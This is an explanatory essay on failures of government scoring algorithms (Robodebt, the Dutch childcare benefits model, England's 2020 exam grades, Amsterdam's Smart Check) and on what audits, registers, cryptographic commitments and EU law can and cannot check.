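Australia pays income support fortnightly, and pays less for fortnights in which the person earned more. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using a method later known as Robodebt to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people referred for investigation by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), describes the steps. The department took a person's annual earnings from tax records, averaged them over the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the earnings they had reported were correct. If they couldn't, the department demanded money back.

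Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings under the averaging rule | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
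| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Under the averaging rule, this person should have received A$50 a fortnight instead of A$500. The department would claim A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

Averaging could also understate debts. Someone on benefit all year who earned A$3,000 in a single fortnight and hid it would owe A$500, the whole benefit for that fortnight. Averaging the A$3,000 over the year gives about A$115 a fortnight and a debt of only A$200. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work. *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, adds that students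 fare especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The calculation was easy to reproduce, even years later. But many different patterns of earnings add up to the same annual total, so repeating the calculation could not show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Establishing that required payslips or bank statements, and the department was pursuing debts from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

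The limit in this case was the law. The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the legal rules for calculating income. Legal advice from 2014 had warned officials that averaging might be inconsistent with social security legislation, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

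After public criticism grew in 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. Officials withheld the lawyer's original instructions, which would have shown that the explanation was untrue. The Anti-Corruption Commission also found that another official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

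Some people won appeals against their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-level tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission recommended a system for publishing first-level decisions with important legal conclusions. Without one, people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn that someone else had already won.

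In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and settled a Federal Court case in which Deanna Amato challenged her debt. The court made the orders by consent, after the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish the debt (BTW Media, 2026). No judge had decided the question after a contested trial, though news reports often describe the outcome as a ruling against the scheme.

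By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A$2,000 per person on average. A 2020 class action settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts; A$112 million was compensation. Lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

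The records were detailed enough to reconstruct almost everything, including who had seen which legal advice, but it took an inquiry with legal powers to get them. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and 115 witnesses gave evidence. The Royal Commission recommended that departments open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. That statement would in effect give ministers a checkpoint they lacked in 2015.

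### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority's benefits office reclaims it later if they weren't entitled to it. From 2013 the office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff should check first. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes the model in its 2020 report on the use of applicants' nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

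The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. Every month the model gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores. The office said that in principle staff checked everything above 0.8 and then worked down the list. A high score could delay a family's payments and lead to a demand for documents. The staff who checked an application couldn't see which indicators had produced its score.

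One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Nationality does matter for entitlement, because a foreigner must be living in the country lawfully. The indicator was a poor guide to this, though, as the authority showed by comparing it with the legal rules:

| Applicant | Meets the residence condition? | Did the indicator add to the risk score? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without a second nationality | Yes | No |
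| EU citizen, registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Yes |
| EU citizen, not registered | No | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit | Yes | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen without one | No | Yes |

An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a valid permit would have predicted entitlement better and treated fewer people as suspect because they were foreign. Since this less intrusive option existed, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator the office used was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found that indicator discriminatory, because the office had no objective justification for the distinction.

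The ban on discrimination should have been a hard limit on what went into the score, but the office had no working mechanism to enforce it. The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Otherwise, the indicator would probably have stayed in the model. The human check didn't protect people either, because staff couldn't see that nationality had contributed to a score.

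Anyone with an application and that month's scorecard could recalculate the score. The decision to check an application was harder to reproduce, because below a score of 0.8 it depended on the other applications. A score of 0.7 could lead to a check in a quiet month and to automatic approval in a busy one. Retraining also changed the scorecard from time to time. The investigators obtained eight scorecards, the oldest from March 2016. The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier training, so the finding covers only the period from March 2016.

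The office also used nationality when it looked for organised fraud. In one case, staff pulled the records of every Ghanaian applicant since the start of 2013, although their own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse. A 2013 request was for monthly counts of applications by nationality. Investigators couldn't establish how often anyone ran these searches, because the employee responsible had deleted them, citing privacy law. One set of results survived in a colleague's files.

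The investigation began with a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority replied in writing that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and didn't use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. By then the investigators had stopped relying on letters, and they visited the office, questioned staff and inspected its systems.

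The state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Parents suffered the heaviest losses when officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error, a practice that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. The findings about nationality therefore don't establish how many of those parents the model had selected. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

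### England's 2020 exam grades

The British government cancelled England's school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It promised pupils the grade they would most likely have achieved. Under official guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS, A level, EPQ, AEA in maths* (2020), schools were to grade each pupil in every subject and then rank the pupils. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, and teachers gave an A or A* to about 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, compared with about 25% in 2019. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades as close as possible to earlier years.

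Ofqual set out its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. For larger classes, it ignored the teachers' grades and kept only the ranking. It then worked out how many of each grade a school should get in a subject:

share getting a grade = school's past share + m × (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for past pupils)

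The predictions reflect how pupils across the country with similar earlier exam results usually do, and m is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find. For an invented class of 20 in which m is 1:

| Grade | School's past share | Predicted for past pupils | Predicted for this year's pupils | New share | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0 |
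| A | 10% | 13% | 21% | 18% | 4 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 8 |
| C | 50% | 45% | 35% | 40% | 8 |

Two percent of 20 pupils is less than half a pupil, so nobody gets an A*, however brilliant the top pupil is. The four highest-ranked pupils get an A. The fifth gets a B, even after a year of A-grade work. The real procedure included a further adjustment to bring the national totals into line.

This method can't work for a class of three, where one unusually good pupil makes up a third of the distribution. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for groups of five or fewer, the formula alone for groups of more than 15, and a mixture in between. It calculated group size from both that year's entries and earlier ones. The exception made statistical sense, but because teachers' grades were higher on average, it favoured pupils in small classes, which are more common at private schools.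 The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensive schools.

The national limit held fairly well. About 28% of the calculated A-level grades were an A or A*, and about 39% of all grades were lower than the teacher's. Ofqual had good reason to want this limit, because inflated grades would have been unfair to pupils in other years and some schools were probably more generous than others. But assigning grades by lottery could also match the 2019 distribution exactly, so meeting the limit was no evidence that any pupil had received the grade they deserved, which the government had promised.

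Anyone with the schools' rankings and past results could have recalculated the grades. But Ofqual had no second set of rankings, so it could not check whether two teachers would have put the same class in the same order. When Ofqual tested the formula on the 2019 exams, the formula gave only about six in ten pupils their actual grade in many A-level subjects. Even this result overstated the formula's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and had to rank the pupils by their real exam marks.

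The problem became clear without an inquiry, when pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020 and protested. On 17 August the government decided to use the teachers' grades instead, according to a notice on the *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This removed the national limit, and the share of A and A* grades went back up to about 38%.

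Ofqual published its technical report on results day, so statisticians could audit the method only after it had produced the grades. The report was detailed enough for them to explain the method's effect on small classes almost immediately. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help in the spring, then objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted the Society's experts to sign.

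### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. More than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, for a larger share of them to be justified, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

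Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and published its methodology in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

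The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently even though it left out nationality. The last row of this table is calculated from the other figures.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
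| Missed, among those worth investigating | 55.6% | 40.8% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on most of these measures, but its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The city couldn't expect to equalise every measure at once, which was also a problem in the dispute over COMPAS. It chose the measure in the second row, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

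That choice can hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 10 wrongly flagged members. If 80 people in the first group and only 20 in the second have done nothing wrong, their chances of a needless investigation are one in eight in the first group and one in two in the second. The groups would still count as equal under the city's limit. In the real data, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely among people who weren't worth investigating.

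To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and a justified investigation, so the model was less likely to treat facts associated with non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

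The city also measured the errors of its human caseworkers, which few authorities do. For the later stages, Lighthouse Reports describes the gaps between groups in relative terms:

| Stage | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch by about 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
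| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western | Men, as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The 14% figure comes from the Pulitzer Center, which also reports that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But in the 2023 pilot, on nearly 1,600 live applications, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications worth investigating.

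The cut-off caused some of the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had been labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A higher cut-off would have reduced the flags, but the cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

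The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. Amsterdam effectively required proof that the model met the limit, as Saparning's stricter test would. It went back to its caseworkers without requiring the same proof for them, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

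In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objection was to the screening itself, so equal error rates couldn't resolve it.

Outsiders could examine Smart Check unusually well. The city released the model and its code. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. The tests showed that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city hadn't looked for, and that reweighting had widened the gap.

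Even so, the city couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The official register entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* (last changed in September 2025), is also misleading. It lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff and omits the pilot's results.

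### Four causes of failure

The cases have different causes, which call for different checks before a system goes into use.

| Cause | Clearest case | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid measure | Robodebt used a yearly average as evidence of fortnightly earnings. | Compare the averages with payslips for a sample of people. |
| Missing limit | The Dutch model had no gate to keep nationality out. | Check every indicator against discrimination law. |
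| Limit on the wrong quantity | England's grades had to match a national distribution. | Ask whether obviously wrong grades could still meet the limit. |
| Limit that held in tests but not in use | Smart Check's error rates became unequal again in the pilot. | Run a trial on live applications without acting on the results. |

Most cases fit more than one row. Robodebt also lacked a gate, since the 2014 legal advice didn't stop the proposal. Smart Check may also have had an invalid measure, because it was trained on caseworkers' judgments about what was worth investigating, and the city admitted those judgments were open to interpretation.

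A remedy for one cause of failure may not fix another. A hard limit would have kept nationality out of the Dutch model, but England's procedure already enforced a limit, and enforcing it more strictly would have lowered more pupils' grades. Testing whether the Dutch indicator was predictive wouldn't have helped, because the office did test it and kept using it for as long as it was predictive.

Greater reproducibility wouldn't have prevented any of these failures, and it can make an invalid measure more harmful. If 1,000 caseworkers each estimate people's earnings in their own way, some of their mistakes will cancel out, and someone who gets a bad decision may get a better one from another official. A wrong formula repeats the same mistake in every similar case. But a uniform mistake is easier to prove and correct once someone finds it. The Australian government could cancel Robodebt's debts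 as a group because they were all calculated the same way.

### How often scoring fails

Known scandals can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar systems worked or failed unnoticed. Suppose a country runs 1,000 scoring systems and inquiries have exposed four failures. Those four cases are consistent with a failure rate of 0.4%, if the inquiries found every failure, or 40%, if another 396 went unnoticed.

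Known failures aren't a fair sample of causes, partly because victims can notice some causes more easily than others. Robodebt sent letters demanding money, and England's pupils could compare their results with their teachers' expectations, but a job applicant whom a model ranks low for an interview may never find out.

Examining systems whether or not anyone has complained about them would give better evidence. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still comparatively rare. The Dutch data protection regulator's investigation of the tax authority's algorithms is a partial exception. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that half of the algorithms lacked proper justification and were discriminatory, although the tax authority considers it an exaggeration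 to call them illegal. Even if the figure is right, it covers one agency with a troubled history, and an algorithm can break data protection law without giving many wrong answers.

These cases also cannot show whether scoring does worse than the decisions it replaces, because that would require measuring both. Of the four authorities, only Amsterdam is known to have tested its human process for bias before a live trial of its replacement.

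## What audits could check, and the records they need

Routine audits could find faults in scoring systems before anyone complains. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that employers use to sort job applicants. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

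### What New York's bias audits calculate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how auditors calculate the "impact ratio" under Local Law 144. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each sex and racial group's acceptance rate by the highest group's, as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by posting the figure, although it might still lose a discrimination case.

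For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Few employers interview half their applicants, so this can miss the disparity that matters. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the employer interviews the top 100:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| In the top 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

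The audit would report the first row.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 200 applicants gave no answer, and 80 of them advanced. If those 80 were all men and the other 120 all women, the ratio would be 0.53. If it was the other way round, men would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.63. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who sees only the 0.90 can't tell how uncertain it is. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools with acceptable published ratios could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule.

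The city's rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Early news reports nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warned that when people don't share an understanding of what an audit involves, a claim that a system has passed one is hard to verify and may give a false sense of security.

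### Who posted an audit, and who checked

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the audits in late 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tool. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. Suppose an employer gives the tool a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and references 20%. The rules don't cover this tool, but they would if the employer shifted one point of weight from the interview to the tool. Nobody outside the company can see these weights. An employer without a posted audit may therefore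 have no such tool, have one the rules don't cover, or be breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

In the audits that employers posted, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a reason to hide a bad result. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not posting, which is at most $1,500 a day.

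Even posted audits disappear, and historical reproducibility fails when they do. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding 116 audits in 44 reports, because the city keeps no central collection. They found that employers and auditors often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. They dropped one report from their data because it disappeared before they saved a proper copy.

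In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. City staff had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same documents and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller blamed the city's procedure, because staff had used neither their own enforcement workbook nor the city's technology office. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so these checks could not have caught an employer that had posted nothing.

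The city was supposed to catch those employers through complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm works on bias audits, reports that the city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The city refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violators without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations. It said it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints would see little evidence either way if most of them are misrouted.

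The city may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department is enforcing more aggressively in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

### Canada's register of AI systems

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. An entry typically gives a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and expected results, though about a quarter don't specify the data. Entries rarely explain how departments train staff to use a system, how often it errs, or what an official should do when its output looks wrong.

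One entry covers a border agency tool that searches 28 collections of personal data and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. An outsider can learn that the tool exists and what it searches, but almost nothing about how officers use the flags, such as whether they treat a flag as a hint or as an order to search someone.

Das and colleagues also found few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, and they cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 government tools had a public one. The other 96% didn't necessarily break the rules, because the directive covers systems that make or support decisions about clients, and many of the tools are translators and chatbots for staff. But readers can't tell from the register which tools lawfully have no assessment and which should have one.

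Chinook, a tool that officers use to process visa applications, isn't listed by name in the register. The immigration department has said that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool and not AI. As in New York, the organisation under scrutiny decides whether the definition covers it. City & State (2026) reports that New York City also relies on its own public agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

### What visa applicants could learn

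Canada has published much more about the system that sorts applications for temporary visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's impact assessment and expert review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The system sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility by itself, but only an officer can refuse an application. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis. That should stop the system from swaying them the way recommendations swayed Kentucky's judges, but it also prevents officers from telling an applicant why the system held up a file. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency, and the department turned down their suggestion to test more complex models because it wanted to be able to explain the results.

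Most of this information is available only within the government. According to the assessment, the department has bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but many of these documents aren't public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long written answer. An outsider can therefore learn that a bias test exists, but not its results.

On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One user asked why Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover, even though the friend had reported C$1,500 for the stop. Others asked whether an American visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together.

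The Reddit evidence is weak. Only about 5% of roughly 3,200 posts concerned these visas, and people with a refusal or a long wait probably post more than others. Publishing the decision tree also wouldn't have answered the question about the layover, because an officer made that decision. The friend needed the officer's reasons, but the refusal letter contained only a standard phrase about his finances.

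A single document can make a large difference, though. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) describes how the immigration department published an analysis of how a similar tool, used for young people's work permits, affected different groups. Immigration lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants, which they could not have learned from the questionnaire's score. One of them, William Tao, had not expected the department to release the analysis.

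### Proving that officials used the announced rule

An authority may have good reasons to keep a rule secret, but then outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same rule to everyone. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017), argues that officials should fix one procedure before they know whom it will help or hurt, and then apply it to every case. The paper calls this procedural regularity and shows how to prove it with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.

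It relies on a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A city that scores AI vendors could use it as follows:

1. Before vendors apply, the city writes its weights, floors and threshold in a file and adds a long random number. It publishes the file's fingerprint.
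2. It scores the vendors and stores the inputs.
3. Later, an auditor gets the file, recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If they match, the city hasn't changed the rule since it published the fingerprint.
4. The auditor applies the rule to the stored inputs and checks that the decisions come out the same.

The random number stops vendors from guessing the rule. If three weights are whole percentages and the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are only 489,951 possible combinations. Without the random number, a vendor who knew how the city laid out its file could calculate every fingerprint on an ordinary computer and see which one matched.

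Kroll and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, with which the city can prove that a decision follows from the sealed rule and the stored inputs without revealing either. A rejected vendor could then confirm that the city had applied the same rule to it as to its rivals.

An auditor needs to close some loopholes in this method. A city could publish fingerprints of ten rules and later reveal whichever rule suited it best, so it must publish exactly one fingerprint for each round of decisions. If the rule includes a random draw, the city also has to commit to the number that starts the draw, and someone else should supply part of that number. Otherwise the city could try draws in private until it got the result it wanted. The city also has to keep the file. The Dutch benefits office could not produce its early scorecards, and fingerprints would not have let it recover them.

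A commitment proves nothing about whether the rule is lawful or sensible. Robodebt could have passed this test perfectly.

### Unaltered records can still be false

Saparning's proposed licence for AI systems uses the same technique for evidence. The assessor stores a fingerprint of every test report and log, and the regulator issues a digitally signed certificate that refers to them. Anyone can later check that the files are the ones the regulator relied on. The signature shows that whoever held the regulator's key signed the certificate, and that nobody has changed it since.

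Suppose a vendor invents a report claiming 94% accuracy, the assessor takes its fingerprint, and the regulator signs the certificate. Ten years later every check still succeeds, because the report hasn't changed. The automatic check Saparning describes tests whether the required evidence is present, correctly fingerprinted and internally consistent. A careful forgery would pass, although he argues that a system can't get a high auditability score "without real logs".

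The Robodebt inquiry found a subtler deception, in which the Ombudsman received genuine legal advice with a dishonest explanation. The advice would have matched its fingerprint, so a fingerprint check would not have caught the deception.

Fingerprints are more useful against deletion and backdating. If every entry in a log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, removing or changing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The authority could rebuild the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a court or a national archive. A chained log would at least have shown that entries were missing after an employee of the Dutch benefits office deleted the searches by nationality.

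A signature also doesn't show that the signer had the power to decide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, had permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. An approval certificate has the same limit. An auditor has to trace the signer's authority to a law or a delegation, and check the evidence against something outside the file, for example by rerunning the accuracy test on new cases.

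### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's duties to keep logs and technical documentation start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that sort job applicants or decide on welfare. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. From those dates, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically while they run, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs for at least six months.

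For most systems, the Act requires logs to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but specifies little else. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The logging duty does not cover the earlier decision to allow the system, so these logs would not include an authority's weights, grades or overrides.

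Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. They probably can't use this right before December 2027. In 2026, legislators postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems, and Article 86 depends on that definition even though it is outside that chapter.

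The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Organisations have often argued that they make no such decisions because a human, or another company, makes the final decision.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed that defence in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to give an explanation would fall on the bank, which couldn't give one, instead of the agency, which could. How strongly people rely on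 a score is a matter of fact, and the bail studies suggest that it varies widely. An authority that claims its officials decide for themselves therefore needs a record of how often they depart from the score.

In February 2025, the Court explained in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her data had gone into the result and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy in each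 case.

Both rulings protect people whom a system scores, but they don't entitle anyone to see the score a city gives an AI system, because that score isn't personal data. Anyone who wants to check it has to rely on the city's own record.

### A minimum record

Each entry below would have exposed a failure or a gap in one of the schemes already described.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each input | Robodebt used a yearly average with no payslips behind it. |
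| Each assessor's score before any discussion | Outsiders can't measure agreement on the AI Safety Index, because the reviewers' grades are confidential. |
| Missing answers, and how assessors treated them | Canada's tool gives an unknown risk the lowest score. |
| Versions of the rule and the system | In Canada, a system that scored 27 got a higher level than one that scored 30. |
| Reasons for the weights | Canada's designers discussed their points with Kaye, but her account has no reason for the 15% deduction. |
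| Source and owner of each hard limit | The Robodebt proposal reached ministers without the legal warning. |
| Margin to each threshold and floor | One point can move a Canadian system from Level III to Level II. |
| Result under other reasonable weights | Different weights could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta in the framework scores. |
| Overrides, with reasons | Most judges did worse than the risk tool, and nobody could easily identify the few who did better. |
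| Later outcomes | Amsterdam's model looked fairer in tests than in its pilot. |

The owner of a hard limit is the person who must confirm that it still states the law correctly and who is responsible for any change to it. Without an owner, a limit can stay in a procedure after the law has changed, or be left out when somebody redesigns the form.

Saparning's audit package already includes the policy version, the evidence, the test results, the scores and the decision. It omits disagreement between assessors and results under other weights. His certificates can be revoked after an incident, but revocation will not reveal a system that consistently performs slightly worse than its tests suggested.

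### The record for one system

Suppose the city from the earlier examples considers version 3.2 of a housing-aid system. The city uses its usual weights, an approval threshold of 0.70 and a privacy floor of 0.60.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% on 2,000 past cases that the vendor had never seen, scaled to 0.70; files attached |
| Speed of review | Six days on average over the last 300 appeals, scaled to 0.80; appeal log attached |
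| Privacy | Three assessors, working alone, gave 0.58, 0.67 and 0.70; average 0.65; notes attached |
| Missing answer | The vendor didn't say how long a subcontractor keeps backups; all three assessors assumed for ever |
| Versions | System 3.2, scoring rule 4, test set C |
| Reasons for the weights | Accuracy 0.5, because an error can leave a family homeless; speed 0.3, because a quick review limits the damage; privacy 0.2, because the floor already excludes the worst systems |
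| Limit 1 | No medical details to outside firms; source: data protection law; owner: head of legal services; met, according to the contract and a test of the system's data traffic |
| Limit 2 | Privacy of at least 0.60; source: council decision; owner: data protection officer; met by 0.05 |
| Score | 0.72, which is 0.02 above the threshold |
| Other weights | Approved if speed has at least half the weight of privacy |
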